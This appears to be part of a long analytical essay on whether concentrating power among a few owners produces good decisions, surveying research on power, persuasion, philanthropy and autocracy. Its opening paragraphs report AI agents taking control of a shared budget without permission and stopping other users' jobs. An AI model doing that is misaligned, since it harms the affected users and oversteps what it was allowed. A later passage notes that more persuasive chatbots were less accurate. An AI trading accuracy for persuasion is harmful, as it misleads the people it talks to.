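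Giving one agent control did not always help. When the researchers reran failed group orders and let only a leader place them, Claude Opus 5 honoured the request 47 per cent of the time, about the same as in reruns with no changes. Requiring the agent to read its messages before ordering raised the figure to 73 per cent.

In the budget setting, the OpenAI and Qwen models also took control without permission, stopping or cutting back other users' jobs four to seven times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher overall. Someone who seizes a shared resource may therefore raise the total value while harming particular people, and measuring only the total won't reveal that harm.

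These experiments are better evidence for an impartial coordinator, or good shared rules, than for concentrated ownership. The experimenters appointed the leader and wrote the rules, so the experiments don't test the hardest step, which is getting rival owners to agree on both. Each owner would have reason to want a coordinator who favoured them.

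## Are powerful people easier to persuade?

Somebody would have to persuade rival owners to accept an impartial coordinator before they could work under one. That person could reach a few hundred owners one by one, but this helps little if power has made the owners less willing to listen, or if their aims are quite different from the persuader's.

### Power and advice

Psychologists study advice with guessing games. Suppose you guess that a man in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, an adviser says 170, and you change your guess to 155. You have moved 5 pounds of a possible 20, so you gave the advice a weight of 25 per cent. If you and the adviser are equally well informed, you should usually move halfway, but most people stay closer to their own guess. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from 17,296 people. On average,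 they moved 37 per cent of the way towards the guess of an adviser described neutrally, and 48 per cent of the way towards that of one described favourably.

*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) tested whether feeling powerful makes people listen even less. In the first experiment, 107 American students guessed the weights of three people, with a dollar for each guess within 10 pounds. The students then wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over somebody, a time when somebody had power over them, or their last trip to the supermarket. They then saw another person's guesses, all within 5 per cent of the truth, and could revise their own. Students who had written about having power ignored the advice completely in 66 per cent of their judgments, compared with 34 per cent for the supermarket group and 26 per cent for those who had written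 about being powerless.

Two more experiments varied the quality of the adviser. The table shows how often students ignored the advice completely.

| What students knew about the adviser | Students who recalled having power | Students who recalled being powerless |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced at the task | 68% | 23% |
| Had practised ten times with feedback | 76% | 9% |
| Average performer | 53% | 31% |
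| Among the top 5 per cent of performers | 56% | 7% |

The powerless students listened more to better advisers, but the powerful ones didn't. Questionnaires suggested that this was because powerful students felt more competitive when they faced an expert, and competitive students were more confident in their own guesses. An owner might likewise treat a scientist's briefing as a contest over who is right. In the last experiment, though, making powerful students feel cooperative towards their advisers led them to give experts more weight than novices. A visitor may therefore persuade an owner more easily by asking for help than by correcting a mistake.

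These results call for some caution. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that Harvard ended Francesca Gino's employment after an investigation into allegations of research misconduct. Gino denies any misconduct, as Byrne reported in *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025). The paper on advice is not among the four that first prompted the investigation, but it helps to have evidence from a team that didn't include Gino.

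*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies. In each, people with more power took less advice, apparently because they were more confident. In the fourth, the more powerful participants also gave less accurate final answers.

In one of the four studies, 208 people about to start business school rated how much power they had in their jobs, and their colleagues rated how open they were to advice. The raw correlation was only −0.09, which could easily be chance. It became statistically significant once See and colleagues allowed for gender, how long the colleagues had worked together, and how good a leader each person seemed. Even then, someone whose power was one standard deviation above average scored only about 0.06 of a point lower for openness on a six-point scale.

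A few sentences about a memory had a very large effect in the laboratory, while actual authority over pay and hiring had a very small one. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size. But the people in the workplace study were 28 years old on average and had about seven subordinates each, and nobody knows whether the effect is larger for someone with seventy thousand.

The size of the gap also depends on whom powerful people are compared with. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 399 studies of power and found that 64 per cent compared powerful people only with powerless ones. Such a study can't show whether power made one group stubborn or powerlessness made the other unusually receptive. Both seem to have happened in Tost and colleagues' first experiment, which included a neutral group. A typical voter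 is probably more like the students in that group, who wrote about the supermarket, than those who wrote about being under someone else's power. Comparing powerful people with the neutral group is therefore fairer, and it gives a smaller gap than the one in the table.

The kind of power may also make a difference. Kim and May (2025), in *A two-factor scale of perceived power*, separate power over other people from personal power, the ability to resist other people's influence. Billionaires have plenty of both. Kim and May found that power over others made people less likely to ask for advice, while personal power made them more likely to.

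The best-replicated finding is that people in general give advice too little weight, which Bailey and colleagues found across 129 datasets. Two teams using several tasks have also found a link between power and ignoring advice. However, most of those studies used students, and a team repeating its own result is weaker evidence than outsiders repeating it to a plan fixed in advance. The more striking claim, that powerful people ignore experts as readily as they ignore novices, rests mainly on experiments by Tost and colleagues.

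### Power and self-dealing

An owner may also accept that the visitor is right and still decline to pay. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave Swiss business students real control over other students' money. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could instead take 50 more points, in which case the follower lost 60, or give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and took 180 from their followers.

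The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose an option that enriched the leader and shrank the total.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

This might not mean that power changed anyone's character. The fourth option was a bigger temptation because it offered three times as much money. And when a leader with three followers took the extra 50 points, each follower lost only 20, which may have been easier to excuse than taking 60 from one person. But very powerful people face the same conditions. They have more ways to profit than other people do, and the losses are often spread across so many people that each loses very little.

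In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked participants what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 per cent chose the selfish option, and the researchers told everybody this before the game began. The leaders then made fifteen decisions, and some received more followers and later another option. Power still made leaders more selfish. Those who scored higher on a test of honesty took less at the start, but this didn't protect them from the effect of gaining power. This fits Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that decent people may not stay decent once they have power. However, the same team ran both experiments, and the leaders in the first earned at most about $21.

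### Persuading officials

Experiments on public officials are better evidence about persuasion here than experiments on students. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) found that mayors and other officials from Brazilian towns were willing to pay to learn the results of policy research, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In a separate experiment, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes on time. This made the mayors' towns 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

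This is the best support for the idea that reaching a few decision-makers can be enough. One briefing for one person could change what a whole town did, and nobody had to convince the taxpayers. But voters had elected these mayors, so the advantage didn't depend on concentrating wealth or taking away anyone's vote. Reminder letters are also about the easiest thing to ask of a mayor, since they cost very little and bring in money. Even so, hearing the evidence didn't lead most of the mayors to adopt the policy.

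Politicians respond differently when they already have strong views. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret information about public services, including comparisons between public and private providers. The politicians tended to interpret it to suit their existing beliefs. The researchers had expected more evidence to weaken this tendency, but it made the politicians rely on their prior views even more.

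Ordinary citizens also bend evidence to fit their opinions, but Christensen and Moynihan, in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, found that politicians were harder to correct. When required to justify their judgments, the politicians relied more on their political attitudes and less on the information they were given. People who have built a career on defending positions in public may be especially good at finding reasons for them.

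A proposal to slow down AI development or tax large fortunes is more like the Danish case than like reminder letters. Most owners already have an opinion about it, and a lot of money is at stake. If they respond as the politicians did, more evidence could make them more certain of their original view.

### Persuading the public

Persuading the public may be no easier, because campaigns find it very hard to change voters' minds. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments from the United States on methods such as visits, phone calls and mailings. Its best estimate of their effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Some early contact persuaded people, but the effect had faded by election day.

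This is strong evidence that mass persuasion is difficult, but it covers an unusually hard task, because most Americans already know which party they prefer in a general election. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and in votes on specific proposals, where party labels are less of a guide. A referendum on an arms treaty might be more like those votes.

Chatbots may also be changing the comparison between powerful people and ordinary voters. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), people talked to an AI model that argued for one candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier research had found for political advertisements. In Canada and Poland, the models moved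 opposing voters by about 10 points.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Talking with a model changed people's views more than reading a fixed message did, and more than a third of the change remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

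Chatbots could make it practical to answer each voter's own worries. If each conversation cost ten cents, a hundred million would cost $10 million, which a large campaign could easily afford. But the participants in these studies had agreed to take part, and most voters might close the window. People campaigning against a treaty could also use these tools, as could owners who wanted the public to accept a bad deal. Cheaper persuasion weakens the case for bypassing the public, but it doesn't guarantee that the public will make a better decision.

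### What wealthy people want

How hard an owner is to persuade depends partly on the owner's existing views. Few surveys cover very rich people, who are hard to find and used to turning away strangers. For *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013), Page, Bartels and Seawright interviewed 83 people in the Chicago area, with a median wealth of about $7.5 million, and compared their answers with surveys of the general public.

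| Proposal | Wealthy respondents in favour | General public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| The government should spend whatever is necessary on really good public schools | 35% | 87% |
| The minimum wage should keep every family with a full-time worker out of poverty | 40% | 78% |
| The government should see that everyone who wants a job can find one | 19% | 68% |

Because the survey included only 83 wealthy people, any of the figures for them could be off by about 10 percentage points by chance. The gaps are much wider than that, so chance doesn't explain them. But wealthy people in Chicago may differ from those elsewhere, and the respondents were far poorer than the owners in the argument for concentration.

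The wealthy respondents were very active in politics, and about half had recently contacted a member of Congress or their staff. If a few thousand people like them held all the power, they might agree quite easily about taxes and public spending. That would be successful coordination, though most people would dislike the result.

Some political scientists think American policy already follows the preferences of the rich. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) examined how much support 1,779 policy proposals from 1981 to 2002 had from people with middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income and organised interest groups, and whether each proposal became policy within four years. They found that the opinions of people with middle incomes had almost no effect once they accounted for the preferences of the affluent and the interest groups.

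Critics reanalysed the same data and reached a less dramatic conclusion. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the affluent and the middle class agreed on about nine proposals in ten. They disagreed on 185, and the affluent got their way on 53 per cent of those, a margin that could easily be due to chance. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) argued that the original statistical method tends to underestimate the influence of the middle class because the two groups' opinions are so similar.

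Gilens and Page reply that getting what you want is different from having influence. They argue that if the affluent changed their minds, policy would follow them rather than the middle class. This is hard to test with data in which the two groups nearly always agree. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, which is comfortable but far below the income of a major owner, so the dispute is weak evidence about billionaires whichever side is right.

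### The Giving Pledge

In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge to persuade the very rich, one by one, to promise publicly to give at least half of their wealth to charity, either during life or at death. The conditions for this kind of persuasion were unusually good. The founders were among the richest people in the world, so they could get a meeting with almost anyone. They had made the same promise themselves, and they let each signer choose which causes to support.

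*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) lists 256 individuals, couples and families who had signed the pledge by 2025. The 57 American signers in 2010 were equal to about 14 per cent of the country's billionaires. By 2025 the country had 876 billionaires, of whom 110, or about 13 per cent, had signed. After fifteen years of invitations, about seven in eight had not signed, even though no one could enforce the pledge. Some signers had probably already planned to give their money away, so 13 per cent may overstate the share the founders persuaded.

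Far fewer signers have given half. Collins and colleagues found only one living couple among the original American signers who had done so, Laura and John Arnold. They had given away about $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so they had given about 62 per cent. The 32 original signers who were still billionaires had become 283 per cent richer as a group, or 166 per cent after inflation. Seven others had dropped below a billion dollars largely because of their giving, though many of them had not started with much more than that.

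Collins and colleagues work for the Institute for Policy Studies, which campaigns against inequality. The institute's press release, *New Report “Giving Pledge at 15” by the Charity Reform Initiative* (2025), calls for taxes that would stop such large fortunes from accumulating. The researchers therefore have a reason to emphasise the pledge's failures, and some of their choices make the signers look worse.

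But the pledge allows people to give at death, so a living signer who hasn't yet given half has not broken it. The institute's measure also gives lower scores to people whose investments do well, because it divides everything a signer has given by the sum of those gifts and the signer's present wealth. Suppose someone had $2 billion in 2010 and immediately gave away half. If the other billion then grew by 283 per cent, that person would now have $3.83 billion and count as having given only 21 per cent. Such growth needn't reflect greed, since the S&P 500 index of large American companies more than quintupled over the same period.

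In another respect, the measure is generous, because it counts money as given once it enters the donor's own foundation, where the donor may still decide how to use it. Of the $206 billion that the original signers had given, about $164 billion went to private foundations and perhaps another $5 billion went to donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors can recommend grants later. The living signers' foundations paid out a median of 9.2 per cent of their assets in 2023, well above the roughly 5 per cent that American law requires, but they still held $120 billion.

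The signers who have died are a fairer test, because they can no longer put off giving. By the institute's count, 8 of the 22 deceased American signers had given away at least half of their wealth, either in life or through their estates. One of them, Chuck Feeney, who made a fortune from duty-free shops, gave away all of his $8 billion while he was alive. The remaining 14 signers had not kept their promise, though they could have kept it through their estates without giving up anything while alive. The number who kept it may rise as executors settle the unsettled estates.

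The pledge has still produced a great deal of money, and persuading one owner in eight may be enough for causes that need only funding. An agreement that needed every owner would be harder to reach, and the owners would also have to accept a common plan and probably a deadline, which the pledge does not require.

### What AI founders have promised

Several leaders of AI companies have made promises of this kind. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and his wife, Priscilla Chan, signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, Elon Musk in 2012, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and his husband in 2024. Anthropic's co-founders have gone further and pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, as the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026).

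Most of this wealth consists of shares in companies that the founders still run, and rapid growth makes such promises harder to keep. Collins and colleagues calculate that Zuckerberg and Chan's wealth rose by more than 4,000 per cent after they signed. Half of what they had in 2010 would be little more than 1 per cent of what they had in 2025. If AI makes its owners richer still, a founder could give away more than any philanthropist ever has and yet fall further behind the promise every year. The founder would also still choose which causes to fund.

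Amodei doesn't think generosity will be enough. In the same essay, he argues that AI could create such extreme inequality that governments should raise taxes on those who gain most. He then appeals to billionaires' self-interest, warning that if they don't support a well-designed tax, an angry public will force a badly designed one on them.

Someone trying to persuade a few hundred owners would need this sort of argument, because it doesn't rely on their kindness. But it works only while the public can still impose a tax the owners don't want. If the owners held nearly all the power, they could ignore the warning.

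## Cross-country statistics on concentrated political power

Rulers who never face a fair election can already ignore most warnings about public anger, and there have been enough such rulers for statistical comparison. If having fewer people to persuade led to better collective decisions, and people outside the ruling group shared the benefits, autocracies (countries whose citizens can't vote their rulers out) should do at least as well as democracies. Most studies compare the two by income per head, which is a crude measure because a few people can take most of any increase, but nearly every country reports it.

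### Income before and after democratisation

Democracies are much richer than autocracies on average, but a simple comparison can't show whether democracy is the reason. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, instead compared the same countries before and after a change of regime. They counted 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it in data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010.

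Countries tend to democratise just after a slump, when their income might have recovered anyway, so the researchers controlled for each country's income over the previous four years and for worldwide booms and recessions. They found that democracy raised income by about 0.8 per cent at first and by about 21 per cent in the long run. They describe the gain after 25 years as about 20 per cent, although the estimate from their preferred version of this model is 17 per cent.

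Two other methods gave similar results. One compared countries that democratised with autocracies whose income had recently followed a similar path, and gave an estimated gain of 20 to 25 per cent. The other used the tendency of democracy to spread in regional waves, because a country that democratises when its neighbours do probably isn't responding to its own economic prospects. It gave a gain of about 25 per cent, but it works only if democratisation in neighbouring countries affects a country's income solely by changing that country's politics.

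Later studies have found smaller effects. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, let the effect of democracy differ from country to country and found an average gain of about 10 per cent. Eberhardt also showed that dropping just 3 to 7 per cent of the observations makes the regional-wave result statistically insignificant.

In *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, Pesaran and Smith (2026) object that the original method assumes the same underlying growth trend in every country. They allow some countries to benefit more than others from new technology, which cuts the estimated long-run gain to between 4 and 6 per cent. The table compares the original method with one of theirs, using the same 148 countries. The long-run gain is roughly the immediate gain divided by the share that fades each year.

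| Assumption about growth trends | Immediate gain from democracy | Share of a gain that fades each year | Long-run gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same in every country | 0.77% | 3.6% | 21.5% |
| Different in each country | 0.95% | 16.4% | 5.8% |

The immediate gain is no smaller under the new method, but income returns to its usual path much faster, so the gains have less time to build up. The 5.8 per cent estimate also has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which makes it compatible with both no effect and Eberhardt's 10 per cent.

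Some later studies are less cautious. *Mastering Panel 'Metrics'* (2019) estimated long-run income gains from democracy of 16 to 26 per cent, using several versions of the standard methods. *Does democracy cause growth* (2019), pooling the results of many studies, found a positive effect even after allowing for journals' preference for striking results. Democracy probably raises income somewhat, though the gain may well be below 20 per cent. If having fewer people in power were enough to improve government, autocracies should have an advantage on average, but none of these studies finds one.

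### What autocrats report

These comparisons may make autocracies look more successful than they are, because governments produce their own economic statistics. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, checked the official figures against satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows and is hard to fake. The same increase in light was associated with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, even after Martinez adjusted for many other differences between the countries.

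Martinez concludes that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. An autocracy whose economy grew by 2 per cent a year would report 2.7 per cent. After twenty years, the official figures would show a 70 per cent rise in output when the true rise was 49 per cent.

The pattern of the exaggeration suggests that it is deliberate. In a Harris School of Public Policy Q&A, Martinez explained that autocracies inflate figures for government spending and public investment, but not figures that outsiders can check, such as those for international trade.

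This doesn't show that the rulers believe the false figures. But if subordinates hold back bad news, as Cotton-Barratt suggests, a ruler may not know the truth either. Owners who controlled the auditors and newspapers could be misled in the same way.

### A wider spread of results

Autocracies also differ from one another more than averages show. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore grew extremely fast under authoritarian governments, while Zaire's economy collapsed under Mobutu Sese Seko. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen, 2018) uses data going back to 1789 and finds that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, over both short and long periods.

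One possible reason is that more depends on who is in charge. This is hard to test because leaders often lose office when the economy does badly, so a new leader may seem to cause a recovery that was coming anyway. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Since the economy didn't determine when these leaders died, any unusual change in growth afterwards probably came from the change of leader.

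Jones and Olken compared growth in the five years before and after each leader's death, and tested whether the change was larger than that country's usual ups and downs. It was in autocracies, where replacing an average autocrat with one who was one standard deviation better (better than about five in six) raised growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. They found no detectable effect in democracies, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

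China's growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent after his death. Across all 57 cases, however, growth was about as likely to fall as to rise after a leader's death. *Leader Value Added* points out that such results show leaders matter in general but provide little information about any particular leader. A country that concentrates power therefore takes a risk, because it cannot reliably tell in advance whether it has chosen well.

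Whether it is worth gambling on a ruler with unlimited power depends on whether the country can recover from a bad result. Suppose a steady government produces 100 units of wellbeing every generation, while a ruler with unlimited power produces 120 nine times out of ten and none the tenth time, for an average of 108.

| | Total over ten generations if the country recovers from a disaster | Total if a disaster is permanent |
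|---|---|---|
| Steady government | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ruler with unlimited power | 1,080 on average | about 703 on average |

In the last column, the country has a 35 per cent chance of getting through all ten generations. The ruler is better in a typical generation and on average, but a permanent disaster also destroys everything later generations would have produced.

This argument is weaker against several hundred powerholders than against one. If they decide together and make different mistakes, many of the mistakes should cancel out. In Jones and Olken's data, individual autocrats had the strongest effect in countries with no political parties or legislature, which suggests that even limited checks narrow the range of outcomes. But the argument is stronger against several hundred powerholders if any one of them could cause a disaster alone, like the destroyers in Forethought's example.

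### What makes some autocracies succeed

In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) distinguished regimes run by one person or a small elite from those in which a party, a legislature or the army's command structure limits the ruler. One of their several measures of concentrated power counted signs such as how many offices the ruler held and whether relatives held any.

In three of the seven main comparisons, regimes run by one person or a small elite had lower income than democracies, by about 1 per cent in the first year after a change of regime. The other four showed no clear difference. Autocracies with stronger institutions did about as well as democracies in all seven. The size of the income difference is very uncertain because the measures often classify regimes differently, even on whether Mao's China counts as personal rule.

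In *Making Autocracy Work* (2007), the economists Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu argued that an autocracy performs well when the people who keep the leader in power can remove a bad one without losing their own position. A ruling party may be able to replace a failed leader and stay in power, but a ruler's relatives usually can't, because they would lose power too. Besley and Kudamatsu found that successful autocracies replaced their leaders more often than unsuccessful ones.

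This is the best evidence here for rule by a few hundred people. A small group can govern well without general elections if it disciplines its own leaders, but a larger group doesn't guarantee this. Knutsen found that single-party autocracies grew faster than monarchies and personal dictatorships. But contrary to selectorate theory, autocracies with larger supporting coalitions did not tend to grow faster.

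### Famine, mass killing and war

Growth statistics contain no real equivalent of the permanent disasters in the numerical example, because most economies eventually recover. Death tolls are a better measure of the worst things governments do.

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. A famine usually threatens only a small part of the population, and a government can often prevent one cheaply by paying people to do public works so they can afford food. Rulers hardly ever go hungry, but elections give them a reason to act, and a free press reports where people need help. In 1943, under British rule, a famine in Bengal killed perhaps 3 million people. India has had severe droughts since independence but no famine on that scale, while China suffered the deadliest famine in history during the Great Leap Forward.

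Critics have proposed several exceptions to Sen's claim that functioning democracies don't have famines. Researchers disagree about how many people died during a drought in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967, and Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 had deadly food crises under elected governments. The hardest case for Sen's claim is Sudan, where famine killed perhaps 250,000 people in the south in 1988, during a civil war. Sen's defenders can reply that these weren't functioning democracies or weren't famines, but if they reject every exception this way, the claim becomes true by definition. A weaker claim, that democracies have had fewer and smaller famines, is much easier to defend.

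Sudan also fits Sen's explanation better than it first seems to. The war had kept much of the south from voting, so the people who starved had little power to punish the government.

Research on mass killing has found broadly similar results. A 2003 study by the political scientist Barbara Harff covered 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. Autocratic government was one of six factors that raised the risk, along with others such as a history of earlier genocide and an exclusionary ideology among the rulers. Democracies have also killed enormous numbers of foreign civilians, for example by bombing German and Japanese cities in the Second World War. Those civilians had no vote in the countries that bombed them, and almost everyone would likewise have no vote if a few hundred owners ruled.

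Established democracies have rarely, if ever, fought wars against one another, although they often fight autocracies. Possible exceptions include the Spanish–American War of 1898 and the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. Democracy may not fully explain the pattern. There were few democracies before 1945, and during the Cold War most democracies were allies against the Soviet Union. Some researchers think trade and open markets explain more of the pattern.

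In a 2012 study, the political scientist Jessica Weeks found that autocracies in which a civilian elite could punish the leader were no more likely than democracies to start military conflicts, while personal dictatorships and military regimes were more likely to. So a small group may be able to keep the peace, as the argument for concentration claims, if its members can restrain whoever commands the army.

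### Problems that democracies neglect

The same incentives that help a democracy prevent famine may lead it to neglect slower harms. Sen himself made this point with the economist Jean Drèze, calculating that India's higher ordinary death rate caused more extra deaths relative to China about every eight years than the Great Leap famine did in total. Widespread malnutrition rarely makes headlines, so it puts less pressure on a government than a famine does.

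Voters may discourage governments from preparing for disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

Climate change is a harder test, because much of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to foreigners and people not yet born. In a 2009 study of 185 countries, Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer found that democracies made stronger climate commitments, but it was unclear whether they did more to limit emissions. This weakness of democratic government would support concentrating power only if autocracies did better, and they found no clear evidence of that. An autocrat can impose an unpopular carbon tax more easily than an elected government can, but may have no reason to do so.

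### How many people live under autocracy

Most of the growth data above stop around 2010, and many countries have become less democratic since then. The V-Dem Institute, a research group in Sweden that rates political systems, estimates that 74 per cent of the world's population, about 6 billion people, now live in autocracies, according to Democracy Without Borders. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) puts the 2005 figure at 50 per cent. The report also finds that American democracy has fallen back to its 1965 level as power has shifted rapidly to the presidency, which matters here because most leading AI companies are American.

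Our World in Data reports that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. Most of that fall comes from the decision to stop classifying India, with its 1.4 billion people, as a democracy. India still holds competitive elections, and it would probably count as a democracy under the looser definition that Acemoglu and colleagues used. Freedom House also finds a decline, with 54 countries getting worse in 2025 and 35 improving. But the share of countries it rates as free has barely changed since 2005, as Richter (2026) notes in *Democracy fading as autocratic rulers gain ground*.

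### From rulers to owners

None of these studies covers government by private owners. Unlike rulers, who command armies and can imprison their critics, owners in most countries have to obey the law, so the evidence on famine and mass killing has little bearing on owners as they are now. It would become relevant if they also controlled the government, which is an assumption of the argument for concentration.

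The finding that individuals matter more when they face fewer checks probably carries over best. Jones and Olken cite earlier research that found chief executives have similar effects on their firms. An owner nobody could overrule might do much better or much worse than a typical government, and it would be hard to predict which.

Owners may find it harder to meet the conditions for a successful autocracy. A ruling party can dismiss its leader because the leader's power comes from an office. A group of owners would have to take away a dangerous member's property, and each might hesitate to set a precedent that the others could later use against them.

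Even in the worst-governed countries, people could flee to neighbouring states, foreign governments could send food, and later rulers could copy policies that had worked elsewhere. If one group of owners controlled most of the world, the people it harmed would have far fewer places to flee to or get help from.

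## Four historical cases

To see how a few people came to agree, or what might have stopped them, we have to follow particular decisions from beginning to end, because comparisons of many countries can't show this. The four cases in the table differ in whether the people in charge wanted something outsiders also wanted, and in whether anybody outside the group could check them.

| Case | Who decided | What they wanted | Who could check them |
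|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Governments and a handful of chemical companies | To protect the ozone layer, and to profit from new chemicals | Regulators, legislatures and customers |
| Panic of 1907 | J. P. Morgan and New York's leading bankers | To stop a run on the banks | Almost nobody at the time, Congress afterwards |
| Russia's bankers, 1995–2003 | About seven businessmen and the president's circle | To acquire state companies and keep them | Voters and parliament, weakly, and later a stronger president |
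| Great Leap Forward, 1958–1962 | Mao Zedong and a few colleagues | To industrialise China very quickly | Nobody |

Cases like these can reveal mechanisms, but four are too few to show how often concentrated power turns out well or badly. The ozone treaty is also one of the few clear successes in global environmental cooperation, which makes it easy to mistake its incidental features for causes of that success.

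### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere and could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase it out completely.

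Very few companies made most of the world's CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) count fewer than half a dozen major producers in *There's Money in the Air*. DuPont, the largest, had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. If having few producers were enough to bring about an agreement, this industry should have reached one soon after 1974.

Instead, the producers spent more than a decade resisting one. DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious danger, but urged legislators to wait two or three years for more evidence. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and two years later its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate other uses. DuPont then helped organise a lobby of producers and users. Dugoua (2023) writes in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that American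 industry blocked the proposal. Maxwell and Briscoe, however, think public interest had faded so much that the lobby was hardly needed. DuPont also stopped paying for research on substitutes, because nobody would buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs were legal.

The discovery in 1985 of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica revived public alarm. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists concluded that the expected growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. One of them also believed that the United States would impose strict regulation unless the industry acted first. That September, DuPont announced that it would support international limits.

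An international treaty suited DuPont better than an American rule because it would also bind the company's European rivals. American producers had lost about a fifth of the world market because of the spray-can ban, while European companies kept selling CFCs for that use.

DuPont could also make money from it. The two most common CFCs earned little profit, and the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Most customers could afford the increase. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $9, or less than 2 per cent, to its cost. But a manufacturer had no reason to pay even that unless its competitors had to do the same. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance between DuPont and environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

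The CFC producers never jointly agreed to protect the ozone layer. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), DuPont broke with an industry that had been united against international limits. European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough, and the French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. DuPont broke with the industry again in March 1988, when it promised to stop making CFCs altogether within two weeks of a scientific panel's report that ozone was already disappearing over the northern hemisphere.

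Having few producers helped because one company was large enough to end the opposition by changing its position. If five hundred equal firms had made CFCs, no single defection would have had that effect. Having few producers also made some practical cooperation easier. Soon after the treaty, thirteen of them pooled their toxicity and environmental tests of possible substitutes while competing to sell them.

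Several other things contributed at least as much. The treaty spurred the development of substitutes, although people often say it succeeded because substitutes were already available. Dugoua counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes and compared them with patents mentioning industrial pollutants unrelated to ozone. Patents on the substitutes were few and flat before 1987. The treaty then increased them by about 400 per cent, or by 135 per cent according to a second method. The rise was gradual, so companies probably had not been hiding finished inventions until the treaty was signed. Chemists had known about the molecules for decades, but nobody had worked out how to produce them cheaply on a large scale or whether all of them were safe.

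The companies agreed to limits because they expected to find workable substitutes, and the limits then gave them a reason to do the research. This is encouraging for other problems that don't yet have a technical solution, including AI safety. But the first step was fairly modest, and the companies could see roughly what the solution would look like.

The threat of American regulation was also essential. DuPont chose the treaty over stricter domestic rules, and it wanted 20 or 30 years for a transition that the EPA wanted to finish in 10. If officials had been unable to impose stricter rules, DuPont would have had much less reason to support any limit.

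None of this explains why countries without major producers joined. In 1990 industrialised countries still used more than 80 per cent of the world's CFCs, but use was growing rapidly in developing countries, which could have built their own factories. A private agreement among half a dozen companies would have left the markets in developing countries open to new producers.

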